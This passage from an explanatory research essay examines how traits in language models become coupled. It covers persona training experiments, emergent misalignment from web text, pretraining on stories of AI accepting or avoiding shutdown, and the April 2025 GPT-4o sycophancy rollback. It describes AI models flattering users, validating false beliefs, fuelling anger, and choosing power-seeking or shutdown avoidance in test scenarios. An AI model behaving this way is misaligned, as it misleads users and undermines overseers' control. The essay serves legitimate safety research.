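It is unclear how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. One extreme view is that the network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant, which people often illustrate as a tentacled monster behind a friendly mask. The opposite view is that the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and every goal belongs to a simulated character. An intermediate view is that post-training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah don't know which view is right, and think the answer may change as post-training grows.

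The answer would affect which traits go together. One of their examples is a model that developers train to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a well-informed character who lies, which could make it less honest about other subjects. Or it might switch to an honest character whose knowledge ends in 2020, which could make it ignorant of other recent events.

A more basic objection, raised by a reader in the comments on *the persona selection model*, is that the theory explains results after the fact and would have fitted the opposite finding just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed friendly after training on such code would also have seemed to confirm the theory. A co-author replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. In about a sixth of them, the answer gives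 every user of the computer access to a file, though nobody asked for that.

Their disagreement depends on one quantity in the calculation above, which is how often a malicious programmer would write these particular flaws compared with a careless one. Neither side had measured this in pre-training text. Careless programmers are more common, but after thousands of examples that hardly affects the result.

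Predictions made in advance would be more convincing. Another reader proposed training a model on documents about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach. Training the model to like the beach should then make it more likely to say it likes football.

### Building a coupling from documents

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, carried out an experiment very close to this one, partly because the persona selection model predicted a positive result. They invented three characters, each with two behaviours:

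- **Acaciawl** has a strong preference for owls and for acacia trees.
- **Quanquer** is an alien who studies quantum mechanics and quantum computing in order to conquer humanity.
- **Ducky** explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents in six styles, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed these with ordinary web text of roughly equal word count and trained a model to predict the next token, as in pre-training. They then fine-tuned this model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour. For Ducky, these were explanations of science in a rubber duck's voice. Finally, they asked the model ten questions about the second behaviour, ten times each, and another language model judged the 100 answers.

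The second behaviour appeared in 0% of answers after either the documents or the fine-tuning alone. After both stages, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and which of two models the researchers used. For example, a model that had learned only to explain science like a rubber duck also encouraged users to let their friendships drift away. Two other judges gave similar rates.

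The questions about each behaviour came in separate conversations, so saying that it liked owls can't have influenced a model's answer about its favourite tree. The connection must be stored in the weights.

The team ran most of its further tests on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows how often the model expressed a behaviour the intervention did not target.

| Test | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
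|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on a similar behaviour instead of the first (two versions) | 0%, 9% | 0%, 10% | 0%, 4% |
| Fine-tune on the first behaviour, look for a third that other documents link to the second | 100% | 71% | 64% |
| Ask for the first behaviour in a prompt, without fine-tuning | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Fine-tune on the second behaviour, look for the first | 100% | 97% | 0% |

The test with similar behaviours checks whether any further fine-tuning would have brought out the second behaviour described in the documents. It replaced the preference for owls with one for eagles or cats, quantum research with chemistry or artificial intelligence, and the duck with Mickey Mouse or a schoolteacher. The second behaviour then appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the first behaviour from the documents. The coupling is therefore specific to the pair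 in the documents.

This control is less informative for Acaciawl than it looks, because the instructions for writing the documents included a rule that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. A model could have learned from the text that people who like eagles don't like acacias. The instructions for Ducky had no such rule, and the rates there were still 0% and 4%.

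The researchers also found that couplings can form a chain. They added 1,000 documents that linked Ducky's second behaviour, discouraging friendships, to recommending whisky as a birthday present for school classmates. These documents did not name Ducky. After fine-tuning on the rubber duck's voice alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers. An automated check of all 8,098 documents in the three experiments found none that described a first and a third behaviour together. A developer could therefore search the training data, find no document that mentions both traits, and still have a model in which they are coupled.

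These documents describe each character far more consistently than ordinary text does. Quanquer's two behaviours are also connected, since the alien uses quantum research for conquest. Ducky comes closest to plain co-occurrence, because nothing about rubber ducks implies hostility to friendship.

A coupling doesn't seem to require a recognisable character, though. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a small experiment by Fabien Roger in which a model first learned to produce a set of passwords. Fine-tuning it to produce some of them again also brought back the others.

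### What kind of mechanism forms?

For each character, Hahm's team tried to produce the second behaviour by adding a direction for the first to the model's activations while asking about the second. Steering the model toward owls this way, for instance, could make it name the acacia as its favourite tree.

The simplest explanation would be that the two directions overlap, so a push toward owls is partly a push toward acacias. The researchers tested this by removing the part of the first direction that lay along the second, leaving the two at right angles, but the second behaviour still appeared.

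| Steering with the first behaviour's direction | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate of the second behaviour | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Highest rate after removing the overlap | 70% | 80% | 60% |

These are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, each with only ten answers, so they probably overstate the typical effect. The small differences between the rows mean little. But at no layer or strength did the same kind of steering produce the second behaviour in a model that was not trained on the documents, so picking the best setting can't explain the effect.

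The result means that two traits can be coupled even if their directions are at right angles, so a developer can't rule out a coupling by measuring the angle. Vennemeyer's team had stronger evidence that praise and false agreement are separate, because their evidence included steering.

It is less clear how the behaviours are connected. Part of the owl direction might represent Acaciawl as a whole, and later layers might derive both preferences from that. This would be a shared mechanism in the ordinary sense, like a gene with two effects. Alternatively, later layers might have learned to go from owls to acacias directly, which is closer to mediated pleiotropy, where one trait causes the other. Or the acacia preference might occupy several directions, and because the researchers removed only one, some overlap may have remained.

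The chain from the rubber duck to whisky slightly favours a direct link between behaviours. The duck and the whisky appeared in separate sets of documents that shared no character's name, so a feature for one named character would not cover both unless training had merged the characters. Ducky's failure in the reverse direction also suggests a one-way link, since a single feature behind both behaviours should work in both directions. But the answers that discouraged friendship were in a plain style, and training on them may have suppressed the duck's voice. Hahm and colleagues suggest this explanation and leave the mechanism to later work.

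### Villains in web text

Experiments with invented documents show how training text can affect a model, and searching real text can suggest how it actually has. Vetter and colleagues took 23 features that caused misalignment when used for steering, and looked for the web pages that activated each one most strongly. They searched one million documents, divided equally among 24 topics, from an open collection that probably has similar content to the models' own pre-training data, which are not public.

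Among the pages that activated the features, the most common subjects were villains, manipulation and domination. Many pages came from fan sites about fictional characters, or from opinionated blogs on political and moral subjects. Some were first-person accounts of abuse. Features for sarcasm activated on pages with a mocking tone, across many topics. The pattern fits the idea that models learned these features from writing about unpleasant people, but a page can activate a feature without having helped to create it.

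The team therefore tried to cause emergent misalignment with the pages themselves. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 suitable pages, generated a question that each page could answer, and removed leftover text such as menus. After fine-tuning on these pairs, at most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. They also had a language model write new questions and answers on the same themes. With these, misalignment reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, while fewer than 10% of answers were incoherent.

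| Source of the newly written questions and answers | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that activated the feature | 10.4% | 6.3% |
| Randomly chosen pages | 4.0% | 3.8% |

The comparison with random pages shows that the subject matter contributed to the effect. The evidence is modest because each figure comes from a single training run. All the rates are also well below those the same team got by training on harmful advice.

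Human-written pages may look more harmless in this experiment than they are, because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. But incoherence doesn't explain every failure to produce misalignment. With 500 pages and a low learning rate, Gemma 3 gave incoherent answers only 4% of the time and misaligned ones less than 1% of the time.

The pages also came with suitable questions, so a question-and-answer layout is not enough either. Perhaps the answers have to sound like an assistant's. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. Hahm's two stages support this interpretation, since documents about Ducky had no visible effect until the model began to answer users in Ducky's voice. But the web experiment did not separate the assistant's style from other properties of machine-written text, so either could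 be responsible.

### Changing the text during pre-training

Text that describes AI systems can change a model's behaviour without a second stage. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added invented documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the text. The systems chose well in one version and badly in the other. For another model, they removed most text about AI.

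They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The documents covered 2,671 of these situations. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

| Pre-training text | Bad choices, covered questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
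| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to questions without documents of their own, while the effect of the bad examples was small and did not carry over. After identical post-training, and with a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples also made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to remove.

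The documents didn't have to be present from the start of pre-training. When the researchers added them only in the final 1%, the post-trained model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout.

This is strong evidence that text can shape an assistant's traits, but weaker evidence that it links them. The documents covered deception, power-seeking and other behaviours together, so a model could have learned a separate lesson about each. The textbook questions don't rule this out, because they dealt with much the same risks. Each result also comes from one training run, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in a real situation. Tice and colleagues found that the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment. This may be because the models had still learned about villains from the rest of their text, and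 fine-tuning could draw on that knowledge.

Developers can also use documents to influence the effects of later fine-tuning. In model spec midtraining, Chloe Li and colleagues train a model on descriptions of its desired behaviour before fine-tuning it. According to Hahm and colleagues, this helps the model generalise from the fine-tuning examples as its developers intended. Documents also influenced the effects of fine-tuning in Ducky's case, but the result was unwelcome.

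### How evenly does a character spread?

If models learn characters from similar text, the same character should spread in a similar way in different models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models from four families to give unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then tested them on others. The rates on the two subjects followed a simple rule:

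Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. For example, if β were 0.5 and α were −0.5, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 31% of home-repair questions, and a model that gave them to 84% of medical questions would give them to 50% of home-repair questions.

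For each pair of subjects, all five models lay close to the same line. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth well for sycophancy, with a median R² of 0.94 (1 would be perfect), but less well for unsafe advice, at 0.67. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training only the first three, so the spread between subjects depends partly on which layers are trained.

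Models trained to be sycophantic on one subject were sycophantic on new subjects at nearly the same rate. Unsafe advice usually spread less, so in this respect sycophancy is closer to a single trait. Shared pre-training text could explain why such different models gave similar results, but so could their shared fine-tuning data and questions. The study also follows each trait separately across subjects, and the spread of one trait is easier to explain than a correlation between two different traits.

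### Where a correlation begins and what maintains it

The contrast between shared mechanism and co-occurrence combines the question of how the traits came together with the question of what keeps them together now. In a learned coupling such as Ducky's, the two behaviours came together because somebody put them in the same documents, but they stay together because of something the model learned from those documents.

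Rewriting the documents could prevent the coupling in a future model, but a model that has already learned from them would need a different remedy.

No one knows how consistent the text has to be to create a shared mechanism. Hahm's documents made up half the words in their training mixture, and all described the character consistently. In ordinary writing, some warm people flatter and others are frank, but nobody has measured the proportions. The link between warmth and sycophancy in today's chatbots could have come from such text, but no one has yet tested this by pre-training a model on text without that association.

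## What did the April 2025 GPT-4o update show about traits bundled in one release?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's several training changes had each looked beneficial separately, but may have caused the sycophancy together. The case shows that one release can bundle traits, and that undoing all its changes at once reveals little about the cause.

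### The update and the rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On 28 April it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that when a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

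### How a reward signal loses influence

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. To make an update, engineers often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into a single model and evaluated it. Training included reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals scored answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them.

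The April changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A reward signal can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose a chatbot can give either a frank or a flattering answer, and its total reward is a weighted sum of the signals' scores. The primary signal favours the frank answer, and two new signals favour the flattering one.

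| Reward signal | Weight | Score for frank answer | Score for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| User feedback | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Second new signal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Adding either new signal reduces the primary signal's share of the total weight from 100% to 67%, and adding both reduces it to 50%, even though the primary signal's own weight stays at 1.

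A common form of reinforcement learning penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. After full training, the odds of a flattering answer are then the starting odds multiplied by e^(g/β). Here g is the flattering answer's lead in total reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.05, the results are as follows:

| Signals in use | Total for frank answer | Total for flattering answer | Flattery rate after training |
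|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| Primary and user feedback | 1.00 | 0.90 | 12% |
| Primary and second new signal | 1.05 | 0.90 | 5% |
| All three | 1.25 | 1.30 | 73% |

The frank answer stays ahead when either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer moves ahead when both are added. If the increases in the flattery rate added up, the last row would show about 16%. The rewards do add up, but the rate rises by more than that because a small change in reward has the largest effect when the two answers are nearly tied.

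The second new signal is hypothetical, since OpenAI named only one. But a change to the training data could have a similar effect by making flattery more common before reinforcement learning begins. If new data quadrupled the starting odds of flattery, the model with only the user-feedback signal added would flatter 35% of the time instead of 12%.

### What the rollback can prove

Complaints began right after the release, and users' requests are unlikely to have changed much over one weekend. This is good evidence that the release made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI's two statements give no sycophancy rates, so the size of the increase is harder to judge. OpenAI also introduced the new system prompt before the rollback, so the prompt may have caused some of the improvement.

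The rollback doesn't show which change was responsible, because it removed all of them at once. In the invented example, it would compare only the first and last rows of the second table. If the real update had contained three changes, a full factorial design would have tested all eight possible combinations. The release and the rollback covered two of these, and OpenAI's separate tests presumably covered three more. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so the separate tests provided little evidence about flattery. If the company kept the separately tested versions, it could have scored them for sycophancy afterwards.

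ChatGPT had also been flattering users before the April release. On 22 April, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported complaints about sycophancy after an update on 27 March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. The company did not want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding.

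The April 2025 GPT-4o update is a clear example of traits bundled by the release process. Nothing suggests that better mathematics depends on flattery, but both came in the same set of weights. When OpenAI rolled the update back, it could only choose between whole versions, much as a breeder who keeps an animal for one gene also keeps the genes linked to it.

### Was user feedback to blame?

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams examined the update's components and found a single cause, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its first statement, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer statement a few days later, it attributed the problem to several changes. None of these accounts describes an experiment that removed only the feedback signal.

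It is also unclear how new this use of thumbs data was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the longer statement, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs data this way before, even though it had collected such data for years. OpenAI's first statement, however, describes such feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models.

Research on other preference data suggests that people favour agreement only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgements. The closest to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In many cases agreement was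 appropriate because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap grew to 23.4 points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 points for such claims.

A slight preference can still have a large effect if training optimises hard for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. The feedback signal could therefore have caused most of the increase in sycophancy even if users only slightly preferred flattery.

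Memory is another plausible contributor. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user directly before a question designed to invite sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement, in which the model validates something it should challenge or qualify, rose by about 7 percentage points. A long passage of general analytical text slightly reduced it, so the added length did not cause the rise. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Because memory adds text to a conversation, OpenAI could test part of its effect by switching it off in the April model, without retraining.

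### A combination or a shared mechanism?

OpenAI's own assessment is the main evidence that the changes in the update interacted. This evidence is limited because the changes that "looked beneficial individually" had passed tests that did not measure sycophancy, so one of them alone might have made the model flatter users. Research on feedback and memory makes it plausible that several changes contributed, but it doesn't show that they amplified one another.

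A shared mechanism would explain why flattery, validating doubts and fuelling anger all increased together. Training for approval might have strengthened one internal feature that drives all three behaviours. This explanation is compatible with either of the others, since one ingredient or several could have strengthened the feature.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, provide some evidence for such a feature. They studied an OpenAI model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They collected 148 pairs of appropriate and undesirable answers to the same prompts, estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference, and steered the model with the 100 features that contributed most. They did the same with a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information.

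The same feature ranked first in both cases. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature the researchers tested. They called it the "provocative" feature because it is most active on heated political argument and steering strongly with it produces incendiary text.

A feature like this might explain why a model that flatters also fuels anger and urges impulsive acts. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't identify their model as the April release, and steering shows only what the feature can do. To test this explanation, OpenAI could check whether the feature was more active in the April version than in the March one, then ablate it in the April version. If the model then flattered less and fuelled less anger, and ablating a matched random control had no such effect, the feature would be a likely cause of both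 behaviours.

Another possible explanation is that the feedback signal bundled the traits. Users may press thumbs-up both when ChatGPT praises their work and when it takes their side in a quarrel. Training would then reward each behaviour separately, so the two would increase together even without a shared feature.

### Tracing one reward signal

OpenAI later traced a different habit to a single reward signal. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

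OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of datasets. Although OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, the training also changed behaviour without the prompt, where creature words increased by nearly the same proportion.

The same comparison would help with the April update. OpenAI could use each reward signal to score pairs of flattering and frank answers, and see which signals scored the flattering answers higher. This would not require training new models, but it would not show how the signals worked in combination.

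### Why the tests missed it

Before launch, the April candidate generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. It also did well in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions. None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

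Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in the A/B tests had liked it.

The A/B tests were not an independent check, because training had just rewarded the model for thumbs-up feedback and the tests measured it again, along with thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers and how often people used ChatGPT. The model was likely to do well whether it won approval by being useful or by flattering people.

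The way OpenAI chose the final version probably made this worse. The company made many versions with slightly different recipes, kept a handful that scored high for intelligence and safety, and then picked the one that users preferred and returned to most. When a breeder selected sheep for body weight, their fleeces also grew heavier. Similarly, choosing the best-liked model tends to increase any trait correlated with being liked.

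### Later checks before launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. It did not promise to retrain a combined update with one change left out at a time.

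For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder, which is consistent with a link between warmth and sycophancy, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this link more directly in their warmth experiments.

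More recent disclosures cover sycophancy less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, includes tests for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model. The company introduced them mainly because of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability.

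OpenAI has also developed a way to preview a whole release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. They used this to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour, none of which was sycophancy. Across several releases, when a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time.

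However, the simulation predicted that replies encouraging emotional reliance would fall from 12.6 per 100,000 with the previous model to 10.6 with GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 32.1. Even an accurate forecast would cover only the combined effect of all the changes in a release. To find which change caused a bad trait, OpenAI would have to run the simulation on versions that each lacked one of them.

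## Which experiments can separate a shared mechanism from co-occurrence?

When OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update, it compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed in many ways at once. Researchers can use at least six designs to find out why two traits vary together, listed in the table roughly from weakest to strongest. X is the trait researchers change on purpose, and Y is the trait that may change with it.

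| Design | Suggests a shared mechanism | Suggests co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate X and Y across models | The correlation also holds within unrelated model families | The correlation disappears within families |
| Leave one ingredient out of training | Removing the data for X lowers Y too | Removing the data for X lowers only X |
| Train on every combination of ingredients | Data for X raise Y, with or without data for Y | Data for X never affect Y |
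| Train on X alone and measure Y | Y changes, although the data contain no examples of it | Y stays the same |
| Steer X after removing Y's direction | Y changes too, at least before the removal | Only X changes, before and after the removal |
| Ablate a component, and a random one of equal size | X and Y both fall, and the random ablation affects neither | X falls and Y doesn't |

The six designs are ordered by how directly they test a model's internals, but a careful training experiment can be stronger evidence than a careless ablation. None of the six can distinguish a learned coupling from any other shared mechanism.

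### Correlation across models

Related models are not independent observations. Ten models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share most of their training, so a correlation among them may reflect a single chance event in that training.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, studied models that rate a sentence as less grammatical when it describes something immoral. Across models, the strength of this confusion had a correlation of −0.71 with the amount of pre-training text. The correlation seems to come mostly from one family of models, Qwen3, so anything else those models have in common could explain it as well as the amount of text does.

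A missing correlation can mislead too. If a company makes each release warmer but also trains it harder against flattery, warmth and flattery may look unrelated across releases even if one feature causes both.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose the company with the invented chatbot trains four versions from one checkpoint. One gets neither dataset, one gets only the comfort data, one gets only the praise data, and one gets both. The company then measures how often each version flatters. Four explanations predict different results:

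| Explanation | Neither | Comfort only | Praise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the praise data affect flattery | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Both datasets strengthen one feature equally | 10% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Either dataset brings one feature close to full strength | 10% | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Flattery increases only when both datasets are present | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The first and last columns are the same in every row, so a company that compared only those two versions would learn nothing about the cause.

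Let F₀, F_C, F_P and F_CP be the flattery rates of the four versions, in the order of the columns. The main effect of the comfort data is the average change from adding them, with and without the praise data:

main effect of comfort = ½[(F_C − F₀) + (F_CP − F_P)]

The main effect of the praise data is the same formula with C and P exchanged. The interaction measures how much the effect of the comfort data depends on the presence of the praise data:

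interaction = (F_CP − F_P) − (F_C − F₀)

| Explanation | Main effect of comfort | Main effect of praise | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the praise data affect flattery | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Both strengthen one feature equally | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Either brings the feature close to full strength | 15 | 15 | −20 |
| Both datasets are necessary | 15 | 15 | +30 |

A main effect of zero for the comfort data points to co-occurrence. The interaction can distinguish the other three explanations, but the main effects can't, because they always add up to the difference between the first and last versions. The interaction is negative when the second dataset adds little to the effect of the first, as one would expect if both act on the same feature, and positive when each dataset depends on the other to have an effect.

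Interactions also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose each dataset triples the odds of flattery, whether or not the other is present. If the rate of flattery starts at 10%, either dataset alone raises it to 25%, and both together raise it to 50%. The combined increase of 40 percentage points is 10 more than the sum of the separate increases, so the datasets interact when measured in percentages but not when measured in odds. Researchers should therefore check whether an interaction remains when they use odds instead of percentages.

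Removing one dataset from the full mixture produces only some of these versions. If either dataset alone nearly saturates the feature, removing one lowers flattery only from 40% to 35%, so both look almost harmless. If both datasets are necessary, removing either one lowers flattery to 10%, so each looks solely responsible.

The full design requires more training and testing. With 400 replies from each version, the standard error in the second row would be about 2 points for a main effect and 4 points for the interaction. Results also vary between training runs, so the company would need to train each version several times. Each further change doubles the number of versions, from eight for three changes to 1,024 for ten. With three changes, the company could halve the number by training only the versions with one change or all three. That would estimate the main effects correctly only if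 no two changes interacted, and OpenAI suspected that the changes in its April update interacted.

Even a complete factorial experiment can't show whether the comfort data raise flattery through a shared feature or through compliments hidden in the replies.

### Training for warmth alone

Researchers can avoid this problem by training on examples of one trait that don't show the other at all. The warmth experiments described earlier come close to doing this. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) reports the full results.

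GPT-4o wrote the 3,667 warm replies and was also one of the five models fine-tuned on them. The conversations covered six kinds of exchange in equal numbers. The researchers included refusals as one kind so that training wouldn't teach the models to stop refusing. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after the second pass, on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

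The paper's summary gives increases in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.43 points, ranging from 4.9 for trivia to 8.6 for medicine. The larger figures must therefore come from particular models or conditions. The average increase was still substantial, because the original models had error rates of only 4% to 35%.

The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the same questions. The increase was largest when users expressed a false belief or sadness.

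| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Only about 4 of the 11 points for false beliefs depend on the false belief, because the warm models already made about 7 points more errors when users expressed no belief. Some of those 4 points could arise because the same increase in the odds of an error adds more points when the error rate is already higher. Warmth training multiplied the odds of an error on plain questions by about 1.5, which adds about 8 points to an error rate of 20% and about 10 points to one of 40%. Warmth training therefore made the models less accurate in general, and its additional effect on sycophancy was smaller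 than the 11 points suggest.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further analyses to isolate the effect of warmth:

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did training damage general ability or safety rules? | Tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests | Little change, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test |
| Did the warm models err because their replies were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877)? | Adjust for length | Warmth still added 6.99 points |
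| Would any fine-tuning on these conversations have done the same? | Fine-tune three models on cold rewrites | Changes ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer |
| Does the effect require fine-tuning? | Tell three original models to be warm in a system prompt | Errors rose by up to 14 points, but less consistently than after fine-tuning |

The cold rewrites are the most important of these controls. The cold models had lower error rates than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. For GPT-4o, the cold and warm training matched less closely because cold training was unstable and needed a lower learning rate. The full results still support the conclusion that the warm style caused the errors.

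### Why did the warm models make more errors?

One possibility is that the training replies already contained a mild form of flattery. In the rewriting instructions included in their 2025 preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but also to reassure and encourage users and to validate their feelings. For the cold version, they had it remove those elements from the warm replies.

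The cold control removed warmth and validation together, so it can't show which of them caused the errors. The warm replies probably contained little outright agreement with false claims, since the instructions ruled out factual changes. But a model trained to tell users that their feelings make sense may also tell them that their beliefs make sense.

A two-by-two experiment could test this by rewriting the replies to be warm or cool, each with or without validation. If models trained on warm replies without validation still agreed with false claims, validation in the data could not be the whole explanation. As a related remedy, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

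Another possibility is mediation, in which a warm opening makes the model more likely to agree later in the same reply. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels low says the Earth is flat, and the warm model opens with sympathy before agreeing. The larger effect of sadness fits this explanation, because sad messages invite the most sympathy, but it also fits a shared feature or validation in the training data. The neutral-opening test described earlier would help separate these possibilities.

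The system-prompt result suggests that some of the connection between warmth and errors existed before warmth training. The prompted models had not been trained on the warm replies, yet asking them to be warm still raised their error rates in some conditions. But the prompt also asked for validation, so this result has the same weakness as the rewrites.

Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted the result from the way people write. People who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, so a model could learn from their text to associate warmth with avoiding contradiction. That would be a learned coupling, but tests of the models' answers alone can't confirm it.

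### Steering one kind of sycophancy at a time

Steering can test a suspected feature directly. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested praise, sycophantic agreement with false claims, and genuine agreement, in which the model repeats a user's true claim. Both kinds of agreement can produce the same words, so a single tendency to agree could drive both.

The researchers varied the truth of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently in their examples. This kept the direction for agreement from also representing praise. They also used only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

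They then steered each behaviour separately and recorded the changes in all three. The table gives averages over the models' layers, in percentage points.

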